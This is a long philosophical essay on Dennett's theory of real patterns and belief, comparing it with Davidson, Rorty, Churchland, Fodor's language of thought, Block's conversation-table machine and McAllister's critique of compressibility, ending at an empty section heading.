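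"Ipso facto" is too strong if it means that successful prediction is enough to establish a causal power. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it, and holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. However, Dennett also says that the difference a causal power makes can be tested by manipulating variables, and the sign passes that test. The crowd grows if the owner in Tokyo puts up the same offer in Japanese, but hardly changes if she changes the typeface. If a cause is something that makes this kind of difference, people's beliefs about lunch are a cause of the crowd.

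Engel thinks that Dennett reaches this conclusion too easily. He raises the problem that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim calls explanatory exclusion. Suppose that a complete chain of physical causes leads from the sign to the movement of a hungry man's legs. If his belief is a further cause, then his walking in has two sufficient causes when one seems to be enough, and if it is not, the belief seems to contribute nothing. Engel adds that if mental patterns systematically correspond to physical ones, laws ought to connect them, and then it is hard to see why we should not reduce beliefs to brain states.

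One answer to Kim's problem draws on the story of the stockbroker, in which countless different finger movements would have placed the same order. The nerve signals in the hungry man's legs explain the exact way he walked in, but not why he would also have come if he had crossed from the other side of the street, or why his neighbour came too. The belief explains both. It competes with the physical causes only if a cause has to push something along, and Dennett considers that notion "pinched", derived from a few examples in physics and chemistry. Philosophers who keep that notion will not be satisfied with this answer, so the disagreement is about what causation is.

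Engel's other worry is how prediction can be reliable without strict laws. He quotes an answer from Donald Davidson, whose views on interpretation are close to Dennett's. Davidson's answer is that when we say an accident happened because the road was slippery, we give a real cause without stating an exact law. Dennett similarly notes that drivers almost always start a car with a key, a very reliable regularity that is not a law of automotive engineering. It holds because cars are expensive, thieves exist and locks are cheap. Dennett likewise expects regularities about belief to hold because they suit the needs of creatures like us, and he expects them to have exceptions.

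### Two interpretations of Ella

According to Dennett, ascriptions of belief can be right or wrong without there being one right set for each person. He brings back the two gamblers, Brown and Jones, and has each of them interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but not everything, because each simplifies her differently. Each predicts what she will do and, as with the dots, allows for some mistakes.

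Dennett gives no figures, but it helps to supply some. Suppose Brown and Jones each make the same hundred yes-or-no predictions about Ella, with these results:

| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Brown right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Brown wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Brown and Jones each predict correctly 80% of the time, far better than the 50% they could expect by guessing. They make the same prediction eighty times, and seventy of those are correct. They disagree twenty times, and each is right in ten of those cases. Neither has an advantage over the whole series, though a spectator who saw only a case where Brown was right would think Jones's interpretation was inferior.

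Counting bits does not distinguish the two interpretations either. By the entropy formula, correcting twenty mistakes in a hundred takes about 72 bits, whichever interpretation they come from. So if the interpretations are also equally long, their total description lengths are the same. On Dennett's view, both describe a real pattern in Ella's behaviour, although they count different parts of it as noise.

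Dennett also explicitly requires that the twenty disagreements have no pattern that Brown and Jones could use. If Brown were always right when they disagreed about food, and Jones when they disagreed about work, a third interpreter could use Brown's predictions about food and Jones's about work and score 90%. Her interpretation would be better than either of theirs, unless it took far longer to state. Dennett accepts that in many cases one interpretation will pull ahead as the evidence accumulates, but says this need not always happen. A small lead would prove little in any case, since a fair coin tossed twenty times gives an uneven split more than 80% of the time.

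The idea comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers say and do, yet give different translations. According to Quine, no further fact would make one manual correct. Dennett applies the idea to belief, and his version is more radical because his rival interpreters also expect different behaviour.

Dennett considers a deliberately hard case for his view, in which Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will decide to kill herself. Brown predicts that she will, Jones predicts that she will not, and she does. Although it seems obvious that Brown understood her and Jones did not, Dennett replies that Jones may count this as noise, just as Brown did when he expected her to order the steak and she ordered the lobster. Her suicide matters far more than her dinner order to everyone who knew her, but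 it still counts as only one prediction out of a hundred when judging which interpretation is generally more accurate.

Dennett considers the objection that a close look at Ella's last moments would have favoured Brown. He agrees that it would, and that even closer study might have revealed the decision earlier. But he says that such study would mean giving up the intentional stance and examining how her brain works, and that neither man could have seen the deciding details from the intentional stance. This conclusion is too hasty, because interpreters do use evidence such as a letter to a friend or a sudden wish to give away possessions. If Ella left signs like these, Jones missed more than one prediction and should have changed his mind. Dennett's conclusion therefore holds only if there were no such signs, or if they supported both interpretations equally, as everything else about her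 did. That is possible, but he gives no example of a real person who has been interpreted in two such ways.

### How an interpretation can fail

Some interpretations are still better than others. To save his prediction, Jones could insist that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded. He would then have to say that she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, explain why she imagined this, and so on. Dennett says that further excuses of this kind would refute Jones. One reason is that every excuse adds to the description length of the interpretation and predicts nothing new. Jones needs only a few bits to list the suicide as an exception, while the story about chocolates takes many more and would probably make his predictions about Ella's behaviour in sweetshops wrong.

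Ascriptions of belief also constrain each other. Dennett imagines a 999-page questionnaire on which people sometimes mark "p" and "if p then q" as true but "q" as false. We could say that these people believe the first two sentences but fail to draw the conclusion. But if they still answer this way after we go over the sentences with them, the best explanation is that they did not understand what they were marking, and so never had the beliefs we ascribed. Similarly, someone who says "snow is white" but cannot tell snow from bubble gum, and has no idea that it falls in winter, does not believe that snow is white, and an interpreter who ascribes that belief to him just because he says the sentence is wrong.

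### Davidson's two thermometers

Davidson accepts Quine's thesis but thinks it is almost trivial. We can give the same air temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. In a passage that Engel translates, Davidson says that we measure other minds with our own sentences, much as we measure weight with numbers. We can match our sentences to another person's thoughts in more than one way, but what matters is what all the adequate ways have in common, which is the fact they all express.

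Dennett objects that the analogy is flawed, and he is right in Ella's case. Subtracting 32 from a Fahrenheit reading and dividing by 1.8 gives the Celsius reading, so using different scales can't make two people disagree about whether a pond will freeze. Brown's and Jones's interpretations make conflicting predictions about what Ella will do, so no formula can convert one into the other.

Davidson could reply that Brown and Jones are more like people with two faulty thermometers than people using two temperature scales. Each is wrong twenty times in a hundred, so neither has captured everything significant about Ella. Davidson's claim is about interpretations that do, and those might differ only in wording. The reply is good if such an interpretation always exists. Dennett thinks there may be nothing more to capture from the intentional stance, in which case both interpretations are as good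 as any from that stance can be. Neither philosopher proves his point, but Dennett needs only the possibility that the best interpretations of a person differ in substance, while Davidson needs them to agree for everyone.

In an earlier example of Dennett's, two people treat the same artifact as different Turing machines. They predict exactly the same behaviour, but one regards as errors some outputs that the other regards as correct. Dennett says there is no answer to which machine it really is. This case suits Davidson better, since he could say that the two descriptions report the same facts in different terms. But it would be strange to say that two people agree in substance about a machine when they disagree about whether it has made a mistake.

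### Rorty and the astrologers

In 1991 Dennett described Richard Rorty as an "irrealist" who thought the pattern was only in the eye of the beholder. On this view, the success of folk psychology might be something its users talk each other into. Dennett compared folk psychology with astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but he wrote that no one has become rich by betting on those patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". Sailors off the coast of Maine do better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. Folk psychology likewise works because it describes something that is there.

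Rorty's own position was subtler, and Dennett admitted two years later that the word "irrealism" had been unfair to Rorty. In *Contemporary Philosophy of Mind*, Rorty (1982) praised what he called the Ryle-Dennett tradition, after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and Dennett, for explaining what beliefs and pains are without asking whether they are mental or physical entities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty (1931—2007)*, he regarded different vocabularies as tools for different purposes and denied that any of them comes closest to the way things are in themselves. He also accepted that people interact causally with their surroundings and that science is extremely useful for prediction and control.

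So Rorty can accept that folk psychology predicts better than astrology. He can say that it is the better tool for living with other people. In his view, adding that it works *because* it matches a real pattern only praises it, without explaining why it works. Rorty and Dennett both draw on the philosopher of science Arthur Fine. In *A Pragmatist View of Contemporary Analytic Philosophy*, Rorty takes Fine to have shown that we should set aside the whole question of realism and anti-realism. Dennett takes from Fine only the advice not to ask about ultimate reality, and still wants to know whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity.

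The nautical chart is Dennett's best answer. Sailors can check the chart against the rocks and identify which error on it caused a shipwreck, so "it matched the coast" explains more than "it was useful" does. Rorty can accept this as a description of what sailors do, but it is hard to see how he could explain the shipwreck without mentioning the rock. Dennett makes a related point about Belgian gold stored at Fort Knox. The gold supports Belgium's finances as long as people believe it is there, even if someone has secretly moved it. Whatever we think about ultimate reality, we need a way to distinguish the gold people believe in from the gold in the vault.

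The weakness of this answer is that nobody can check an interpretation of Ella against her beliefs, as a sailor can check a chart against a rock. They can only check it against what she does next. That is enough to rule out astrology, but when Brown's and Jones's interpretations predict equally well, it leaves Rorty's view and Dennett's hard to tell apart.

### Churchland's better pattern

Paul Churchland expects neuroscientists to find something so much better than folk psychology that people will stop talking about beliefs, at least in science. He compares a spoken sentence to a shadow. In a passage Dennett quotes, he calls the sentence a "one-dimensional projection" of a solid with four or five dimensions, which is the speaker's real state. Dennett likes this idea, and he too thinks that language makes our states look more definite than they are, because words come in separate units. He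 regards a statement about belief as an indirect measurement of a complicated reality spread through the brain and body.

Dennett agrees that a sufficiently detailed description of the brain would predict some of what counts as noise in folk psychology. But such a description might be hardly shorter than a complete record of every nerve cell, and would take far too long to use. It would be no more reason to give up beliefs than particle physics is to give up tables and chairs. Dennett allows that a better general-purpose system could turn up.

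But Churchland could bet on something much more compact than a complete record, as his four or five dimensions suggest. Suppose neuroscientists found a description of Ella that was no longer than Brown's but was right 95 times in a hundred, including on most of the twenty occasions when Brown and Jones disagreed. It would be a better pattern by every measure Dennett uses, and it might contain nothing that corresponded to either man's list of her beliefs. Dennett calls Churchland's prediction a hunch and argues that there is no particular reason to expect such a discovery, but he has no argument that it cannot happen.

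Even so, the discovery would not show that beliefs had never been real in Dennett's sense. Jones's bar code remained a real pattern after Brown found a more accurate one, because it still did better than chance. Likewise, Brown's pattern would still be 80% accurate. Churchland would have shown that belief talk was a poor choice for science, but he would need a stricter standard of reality to conclude that there are no beliefs. Engel suggests that if scientists could match each pattern of belief with a physical pattern, they could use folk psychology to find the physical patterns and then discard it. That might be true for beings who could do the calculations quickly enough, but people who want to know whether someone will duck would still need it.

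### Realism when the observer chooses

According to Dennett, Ella's case implies that two systems of belief attribution could differ substantially with no deeper fact to show that one of them gives her real beliefs, and the choice between them would then be "up to the observer". Many philosophers would say that realists deny exactly this. Engel concludes that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to satisfy a realist's intuitions.

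Choosing a pattern does not make it real, however. Brown cannot decide how well his interpretation will score. His scores 80%, and one picked from a horoscope would have scored about 50%. It is also an objective fact that Jones's interpretation does as well as Brown's. Brown and Jones can decide only which of the two successful interpretations to use, and they may reasonably choose the one they find easier to apply.

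But the two interpretations contradict each other. Ella cannot both intend to kill herself and have no such intention at the same moment, whereas a road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be correct because they describe different things. If both patterns are equally real and nothing else settles the matter, a realist can say only that she has the intention according to Brown's interpretation and lacks it according to Jones's. There is then no plain fact about what she intended, although there are plain facts about what she did and how well each man predicted it.

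Dennett is therefore a realist about some beliefs and not about others. If every good interpretation ascribes the same belief to Ella, he can say she has it, without mentioning any interpreter. Most of her beliefs are probably like this, such as her beliefs that she has a head and that lunch costs money. If equally good interpretations conflict, he has to say there is no fact about what she believes. Dennett thinks claims about what a biological trait is for can be indeterminate in the same way. But he insists that there is a fact about whether Lee Harvey Oswald and Jack Ruby were working together, even if nobody can discover it.

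By then Dennett had come to think that calling his view "mild realism" was also a tactical mistake, and he invited metaphysicians to classify it. The name matters less than whether anything could settle the cases in which Brown and Jones tie. All their evidence comes from Ella's behaviour, so anyone who thinks there must be a fact about what she intended has to look for it elsewhere, most naturally inside her head.

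## What does Fodor's realism demand beyond a pattern in behaviour?

Fodor held that an intention is a particular structure in a person's head. If he is right, Ella either had the intention to kill herself or did not, however well Brown and Jones each predicted her behaviour, so one of them was wrong about her. Dennett calls this view industrial-strength realism. Fodor set it out in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987), and Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006) reprints the central chapters.

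### Sentences in the belief box

According to Fodor, to believe that it is going to rain is to have a symbol in your head, in what he calls your "belief box", that means it is going to rain. If the same symbol were in your "hope box", you would be hoping for rain. The boxes are shorthand for what a symbol does. In the belief box, the rain symbol might make you take an umbrella, while in the hope box it might make you check the forecast.

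Fodor holds that an organism has an attitude, such as belief, toward a proposition P if and only if it stands in a certain computational relation to a mental representation that means that P. He adds that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. When you think "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", an inner token (a particular occurrence of a symbol) that means it is going to rain causes another that means you will go indoors. Together these claims make up his representational theory of mind.

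The inner symbols belong to a language of thought, which has a grammar. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that proponents of this view mean it literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* credits William of Ockham with the first systematic treatment, in about 1323, and Fodor's 1975 book with the modern revival.

Fodor's account combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that beliefs have inner vehicles, physical states that carry their content as ink carries the content of a written sentence. The second is that these vehicles are separate items, each able to cause things. The third is that they have sentence-like parts, so the symbol for "John loves Mary" contains symbols for John, Mary and loving.

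An argument that beliefs have vehicles, meaning physical things that carry their content, does not show that beliefs are separate causes or that they have parts. A car's oil warning light is a vehicle, and it makes the driver stop, but no part of it means "oil" or "low". A town map is a vehicle for thousands of facts, but it does not have a separate mark for each. The same few lines show that the station is north of the river and that the river is south of the station. If people stored beliefs as maps store facts, their beliefs would have vehicles, but nobody could remove one belief without changing others.

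### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor's 1975 argument begins with how people make decisions. A person believes that certain actions are open to her, works out the probable consequences of each, ranks them and chooses accordingly. Most of the consequences she considers never happen. For example, Sydney may stay at home because she expects a long queue at the shop. Something in her that represents the queue can affect her choice, even though the queue itself cannot, because she never joins it and it may not exist. Fodor's conclusion, "No representations, no computations", is that this model of choice requires inner representations.

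To show that the inner vehicles of thought have sentence-like parts, Fodor appeals to productivity, the capacity to produce an unlimited number of different thoughts. English has no longest sentence, and people understand sentences they have never heard because they know the words and the ways of combining them. People can also work out what to do in situations they have never met. A finite brain has no room for a separate symbol for every possible thought, so Fodor infers that it builds complex symbols from a limited stock of parts.

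Dennett replied in *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), a review of Fodor's book that he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). He doubted that the argument worked for all the animals Fodor had in mind. A mole or a chicken chooses mainly between fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating. Even with a dozen variations on each, forty-eight simple signals would be enough. Dennett also asked how a fish finding its proper depth differs from a diving bell, which settles at its depth through smaller and smaller corrections without computing anything.

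The argument still applies to people. But unlimited thought is an idealisation for them too, as Fodor acknowledged, since nobody will ever have a thought with a billion clauses.

The argument from systematicity does not need the idealisation. According to *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, Fodor reasons that understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it conveys, and that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". So anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. Fodor explains this by proposing that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. If each thought were instead a separate state without parts, like a warning light, we would expect to find people who could think one but not the other.

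Reusable parts also save a great deal of storage. With just fifteen symbols, ten for people and five for relations, and a way of combining them, a mind can form 500 thoughts about who stands in which relation to whom.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists a similar argument from inferential coherence. People who can draw one inference of a certain form can usually draw others of the same form. Someone who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" does not have to learn separately to infer "it is late" from "it is late and dark".

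*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin 2009) defends the claim that thought is systematic against critics who deny it. An interpretationist can accept this claim but explain systematicity differently. We would not say that a man believes John loves Mary if he could not tell this from Mary's loving John, just as we would not credit someone with beliefs about snow if he could not tell it from bubble gum. Systematicity would then be a condition for ascribing such beliefs. Fodor could answer that an interpreter's standards do not explain how people meet this condition. That is a good answer, but his argument then depends on there being no other mechanism that explains this as well as sentence-like parts do.

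Fodor also had experimental evidence for vehicles. People find it easier to take the spades out of a pack of cards than to leave in all the cards that are not spades, unless they think to rephrase the second instruction. Both instructions produce the same two piles, so we could not tell from the piles alone which one someone had followed. The difference in difficulty suggests that people work from a particular inner formulation. Dennett accepted that results like this establish the reality of something rather like a representation, at least in human beings. But he did not think we ascribe beliefs in order to predict delays and slips, so he could say that the robot Sally shares Mary's beliefs.

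Fodor's theory of learning added a much less popular claim, that the inner code can express what a word applies to before a child learns the word. He thought that a child learns "airplane" by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. The child has to make the guess in the inner code, so the code must have been able to express it from the start. On this account, everyone is born with the means to construct an inner phrase that covers airplanes, though not with a single inner word for them. Dennett found this hard to accept. Readers who agree with him can still accept inner sentences, as long as they think people can acquire new symbols in some other way.

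### How one thought can cause another

Fodor thought the parallel between the causes of our thoughts and the reasons for them was one of the most striking facts about the mind. At the end of "The Speckled Band", for example, Sherlock Holmes tells Watson that he came to suspect the doctor's snake after noticing a ventilator, a dummy bell-rope hanging down to the bed, and that the bed was clamped to the floor. His account of what caused his suspicion is also a good argument for it, which is why it convinces Watson. This parallel needs explaining because physical causes do not normally depend on meaning, just as a key opens a lock because of its shape, regardless of what is written on its label.

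Fodor found the explanation in logic and computing. We can build a machine that detects only the shapes of symbols, not their meanings, and prints the first of any two sentences joined by the sign for "and". It still never passes from a truth to a falsehood. More elaborate machines can carry out long proofs in the same way. If thoughts are symbols with a suitable form, a purely physical process can lead from one thought to another that the first supports. Fodor regarded this as the beginning of an answer to the question "How is rationality mechanically possible?"

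This argument supports Fodor's realism more strongly than the argument from decisions does. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of what Claudius did, and the same belief makes Hamlet treat Gertrude badly. Fodor infers that a single item has both the content and the causal power, which is the claim that beliefs are separate causes. The argument also supports the claim that beliefs have sentence-like parts, because a machine can extract a sentence from a longer one only if the longer one contains it.

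Dennett sided with Fodor against the obvious objection that an inner sentence needs an inner reader, who would need sentences in his own head, and so on without end. A command stored in a computer takes effect through switching circuits, with no one inside to understand and obey it. Dennett thought this showed how to explain thinking without an inner self to do it, which David Hume had tried and failed to do.

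Dennett objected instead to inferring what produces behaviour from how we predict it. Suppose hamsters make choices that fit Bayes's rule for weighing evidence. We can then predict their choices by writing out the calculation, but Dennett utterly disbelieved that their brains must contain its formulas. In his view, an inner state has its content because of its function in the whole system. Not every structure can perform every function, so structure still matters: "If our brains were as homogeneous as jelly we could not think." He therefore expects plenty of structure in the head and allows that thinking may require inner representations. He denies only that these must match, line by line, the reasoning an interpreter writes down.

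Fodor's machine shows that inner sentences could explain rational thought. He concluded that they do by adding the premise that computation over symbols was the only remotely plausible model of thinking. That premise was easier to defend in 1975 than it is today, when neural networks can also produce chains of reasoning.

### The queen and the zebras

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early", and the tendency emerged from instructions about other things. Dennett saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between people's beliefs and the processes in their brains.

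Fodor quotes this passage in *Psychosemantics* and agrees that the program has no symbol for the rule. He also argues that a computer need not contain symbols for any of its rules, because an engineer can build them into the wiring. At least some rules have to be in the wiring, because a computer whose rules were only written down would be as inert as a blackboard with the rules chalked on it.

In reply, Fodor distinguishes a system's rules from the thoughts it works on. To choose a move, the chess program compares possible positions, so it needs symbols for those positions. It never evaluates whether to bring its queen out early, so it needs no symbol for that. Fodor's slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", means that whenever a thought is an episode in a mental process, there must be an inner token with the same content. He says his theory is false if this ever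 fails to hold, so we could test it by examining a system's internal states.

Tacit beliefs raise a different problem. You have probably never considered whether zebras in the wild wear overcoats, but you have believed for years that they do not. Dennett thought it implausible that you had worked this out as a child, even unconsciously. Fodor answers that the belief was only a disposition. What you believed follows from thoughts you have had, by principles of inference you accept. The belief causes nothing until it occurs to you, so he thinks his theory need not settle exactly which beliefs of this kind a person has.

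Dennett had pointed out ten years earlier that this move would bring back the dispositions that Fodor had mocked other philosophers for relying on. Fodor's criterion also counts far too much as belief. If people believe everything that follows from what they accept, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows, including those no one has proved. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two contradictory beliefs would believe everything.

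Unconsidered beliefs also seem to have effects. Suppose a tourist on safari sees a zebra in an overcoat and stops in surprise. The natural explanation is that she believed zebras do not wear overcoats. Fodor has to say either that the thought occurred to her at that moment, or that something else surprised her, such as a mismatch with the zebras she remembered. He may be right, but in the second case we have a good everyday explanation that relies on a belief that was not among the causes.

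Fodor accepts that his theory will not fit everything we ordinarily say about beliefs, and compares it with chemistry. Chemists say that water is H₂O, although the water in the Charles River contains other things too. Pure water is the core case, but common sense was still right that there is water in the river. For Fodor, the core cases of belief are those in which a thought takes part in a mental process. He also accepts that there can be inner symbols without corresponding beliefs. When you tie your shoes, your nervous system may process symbols for the position of each lace, but you do not have a thought for every symbol.

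The comparison is fair, but it leaves open how much of folk psychology belongs to the core. Sydney's thought about the beer probably does. "He thinks the rules don't apply to him" looks more like the remark about the queen, since the man may never have had that thought. The more of our talk about beliefs is like this, the less of it Fodor's theory explains and the more Dennett's account has to cover. Neither philosopher tries to estimate the proportions.

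### Two ways to make the same bars

Dennett and Fodor agree that folk psychology usually predicts well and sometimes fails. Dennett used his black-and-white frames to show how their explanations of this differ. The program that printed the original six frames contains the bar code without any noise. As Dennett interprets Fodor, belief works in the same way. The brain contains an exact pattern of inner sentences, which various errors partly hide by the time it reaches behaviour. A "syntactoscope", Dennett's imaginary instrument for reading the shapes of inner symbols, would show the pattern more clearly than behaviour does.

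One of Fodor's examples fits this description. The Reverend Spooner, famous for swapping sounds, once asked "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" Fodor assumes that Spooner had an exact intention, to ask whether anybody would pick his hat up, and that some mechanism then introduced noise by scrambling the words.

Dennett made three more frames by a process that was almost the reverse. He first scattered black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced columns, which gave dark bands with blurred sides. His program then repeatedly chose a vertical strip of three dots at random and let the dots vote, with the majority deciding the colour. If a share p of the dots in a column are black, and we treat the dots as independent, the chance of a black majority is

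3p² − 2p³.

A column that starts 60% black therefore becomes about 65% black after one round of voting, 72% after two and 80% after three. A column that starts 40% black moves toward white at the same rate. The blurred bands turn into bars with fairly sharp edges, although the program never contained a perfect bar code.

Dennett and Churchland think that language makes mental states seem more definite in a similar way. Someone asked whether there is beer in the fridge will usually say yes, no or "I don't know", and each answer sounds like a report of a definite inner state, even if the underlying state is a matter of degree.

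The two processes produce slightly different patterns. Adding noise to perfect bar code almost always leaves the edges exactly ten dots apart, while voting often puts them a dot too far to one side. Dennett admits this difference but says it can be rational to ignore it and call both patterns bar code. That is a sensible way to describe the frames, but Fodor's claim is about the process that produces the pattern, and the displaced edges are evidence of which process that was.

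Similar evidence might exist for belief. If beliefs get their definiteness from language, people should seem more definite when they talk than when they act. A man may say flatly that a bridge is safe and still cross it carefully. Fodor could explain a single case by saying that the man had low confidence in his belief or was also afraid of heights. A consistent gap between talk and action, across many people and subjects, would be harder for him to explain.

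Fodor agrees with Dennett that orderly behaviour alone does not prove there are inner rules. He notes that the planets obey Kepler's laws, but nobody supposes that they think about those laws. Dennett uses the example of a bird's wing to make the same point about good design. So the two disagree mainly about the thoughts themselves, and whether each thought that causes something has its own token in the head.

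### The case since 2023

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum renewed the case for inner sentences in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They list six properties of a language-like code and look for them in experiments, rather than arguing from what any thinker must be like. Such a code has separate parts, which keep their identity when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". It also has predicates that apply to subjects, logical operators such as "not" and "or", abstract contents, and a form that allows many kinds of inference. A code could have some of these properties without the others, so they argue that finding several together is evidence of a language of thought.

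Some of their evidence comes from vision. People who look briefly at several coloured bars may later remember a bar's tilt but forget its colour. This suggests that the visual system records the two properties as separate parts, whereas a picture of the bar would tend to lose both together. Other evidence comes from young children and animals. When they see that one of two hiding places is empty, they look in the other, as if they had reasoned "A or B, not A, so B". The three philosophers also point out that automatic likes and dislikes, which many psychologists had attributed to simple association, can change after a person hears a single statement.

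They do not claim that all thinking takes this form, and they allow for images, maps and networks of associations. The vision results support sentence-like parts, but in states that few people would call beliefs. The results about likes and dislikes concern states closer to belief. The animal experiments are harder to interpret, since an animal could look in the second place because it has given up on the first. Researchers have designed versions with more hiding places to rule this out.

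In a commentary published with the paper, David Chalmers distinguished the claim that mental representations have structure from Fodor's stronger claim that thinking consists of operations on symbols. He argued that the evidence supports the first claim but leaves the second unproved. In another commentary, Sam McGrath and colleagues asked whether having the six properties is what makes something a language of thought or only a sign of one. On the first view, a neural network with all six has a language of thought however it is wired, while on the second, someone still has to find the mechanism behind the properties.

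### A machine with an answer for everything

Dennett's view also faces a difficult test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that matches everything said so far and prints the next line. It talks as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence we see in its answers belongs to the programmers.

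Dennett's compression criterion does not exclude this machine, even though a giant table is far from a short description. The criterion applies to data, and here the data are the conversations. If the machine and a human being produce the same transcript, any description that shortens one shortens the other by the same number of bits. An interpreter who says "it thinks Paris is in France" will predict both equally well. By the standard of *Real Patterns*, the machine's beliefs are as real as the person's.

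Applying the criterion to the table itself does not help either. The table is enormous but far from random, since every line in it is something a sensible speaker might say. A program that could converse sensibly would be a much shorter description of it. So the table also contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone can write that program.

Dennett could reply that nobody could ever build the machine. Suppose a person has only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, and an hour allows thirty turns. The table then has to cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections between its nerve cells, so it cannot work by looking up its answers. This makes sensible conversation excellent evidence that a speaker has some more compact way of producing it. But this reply does not answer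 Block's question, which was whether the machine would be thinking if it did exist.

The better reply is to require that a believer produce its behaviour from something much shorter than a list of that behaviour. This condition would exclude Block's machine but not people. Dennett would have to give up the idea that anything predictable from the intentional stance counts as an intentional system "whatever its innards". He would not have to accept Fodor's theory, because a compact process need not contain a separate token for each belief, or tokens with sentence-like parts.

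Requiring inner sentences would not be enough to exclude Block's machine, because its table is full of sentences, and they cause everything it types. Fodor can exclude it because he also requires that one thought lead to another through their form. The machine only matches strings and copies out the next line, so it never gets from "it is going to rain" to "I'll go indoors" by anything like an inference.

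## Is compressibility enough to make a pattern real?

If the only test of whether a system has beliefs is whether describing it in terms of beliefs shortens the record of what it does, Block's machine passes as easily as a person. Philosophers of science have raised similar doubts about compressibility by considering oceans, gases and genomes. McAllister (2026) takes the most radical view in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, arguing that no test can separate real patterns from unreal ones, so if any pattern is real, they all are.

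### Any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister's argument begins with arithmetic. Let E be a dataset, such as a list of measurements, and let A be any other list of the same length. Subtract A from E item by item and call the result R. Then

E = A + R.

For any choice of A, some R makes the equation true. Scientists call A the pattern and R the noise, but the equation gives no reason to prefer one choice of A over another.

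In practice, scientists divide up the same data in several ways. The sea surface is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the earth's rotation. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the earth's gravity varies from place to place. At the Panama Canal, it is about 0.2 metres higher on the Pacific side than on the Atlantic side, and oceanographers explain differences on this scale by factors such as tides, currents and winds. The local patterns take far longer to describe than the very simple equator-to-pole pattern, but they fit the measurements much better, since the simple pattern leaves large discrepancies.

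Dennett could accept all this, since he counted both of his gamblers' patterns as real. But McAllister also argues that Dennett has no way to rule out any pattern as unreal. McAllister thinks a test of reality must not assume which structures the world contains or depend on our preferences, so we cannot simply decide, for example, that a pattern is real if it has less than 10% noise.

One of the tests McAllister rejects is projectibility, which is whether a pattern holds beyond the data in which we found it. Suppose that bar code fits one frame with 25% noise and the next with 30%. Bar code plus a suitable remainder still gives the second frame exactly, so McAllister thinks we have learned only that there was more noise than we expected, not that the pattern failed to project. He adds that if we had all the data science will ever collect, there would be nothing left to predict, and we would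 still want to know which patterns in them were real.

He also rejects economy of description as a test of whether a pattern is real, because how well a pattern compresses data depends on the noise as well as the pattern. In an experiment, a structure in the world might cause pattern P, and P might give the shortest description of the results. We could then change the other causes so that a different pattern, Q, gives the shortest description, although the structure still contributes P. By this test, P would be real in the first experiment and Q in the second.

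McAllister concludes that every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world. He reasons that the world produced all of E, so something in the world must have produced each component of it. A component that one scientist discards as noise may be evidence for another. For example, astronomers ignored the lines that ozone in the earth's atmosphere left in their recordings of starlight until R. Elizabeth Griffin used the same recordings to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

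### What the arithmetic leaves out

The ozone example shows that noise can have causes worth studying, but not that every possible A has its own cause. Suppose A lists the sea off Iceland as a kilometre higher than it is, and R subtracts that kilometre. The total is correct, but nothing ever raised or lowered the sea by a kilometre. The causes have to account for the total, but not for every pair of numbers that adds up to it.

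Counting bits also lets us distinguish between descriptions that satisfy the equation. We can describe frame D as bar code with nine wrong dots, which takes a little over a hundred bits. We could instead choose 900 random dots as A and let R mark where they differ from D. A would take 900 bits, and R would take about 900 more because roughly half the dots would differ. This second description is about twice as long as the bit map.

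The argument about the two experiments is weaker than it looks. A code fixed in advance will almost never save a hundred bits by chance. So if Q shortens the new results by that much, the pattern almost certainly has a cause, and the obvious candidates are the causes we rearranged. Q is then no longer an unreal pattern. McAllister is right that a short description does not identify the cause of a pattern, but Dennett never claimed that it did.

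Projectibility does have a non-arbitrary boundary, which is how well we could predict without the pattern. If half the dots are black, guessing gets 50% wrong, so bar code with 30% noise is still well worth having. McAllister is right that it makes no difference when we collected the data. But even with all the data that science will ever have, we could look for a pattern in one half and test it on the other. The test works because the test data played no part in choosing the pattern.

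If all patterns were equally real, an astrologer's account of Ella would be as real as Brown's, and we would have to prefer Brown's on other grounds. Some supporters of patterns accept this. Andersen (2024) argues in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that critics who invent perverse patterns misunderstand the definition, which should not by itself rule any substantive example in or out. That is a reasonable use of the word "pattern", but we need a further condition to tell whether beliefs are real in a way that astrologers' patterns are not.

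### Patterns that nothing cheaper can replace

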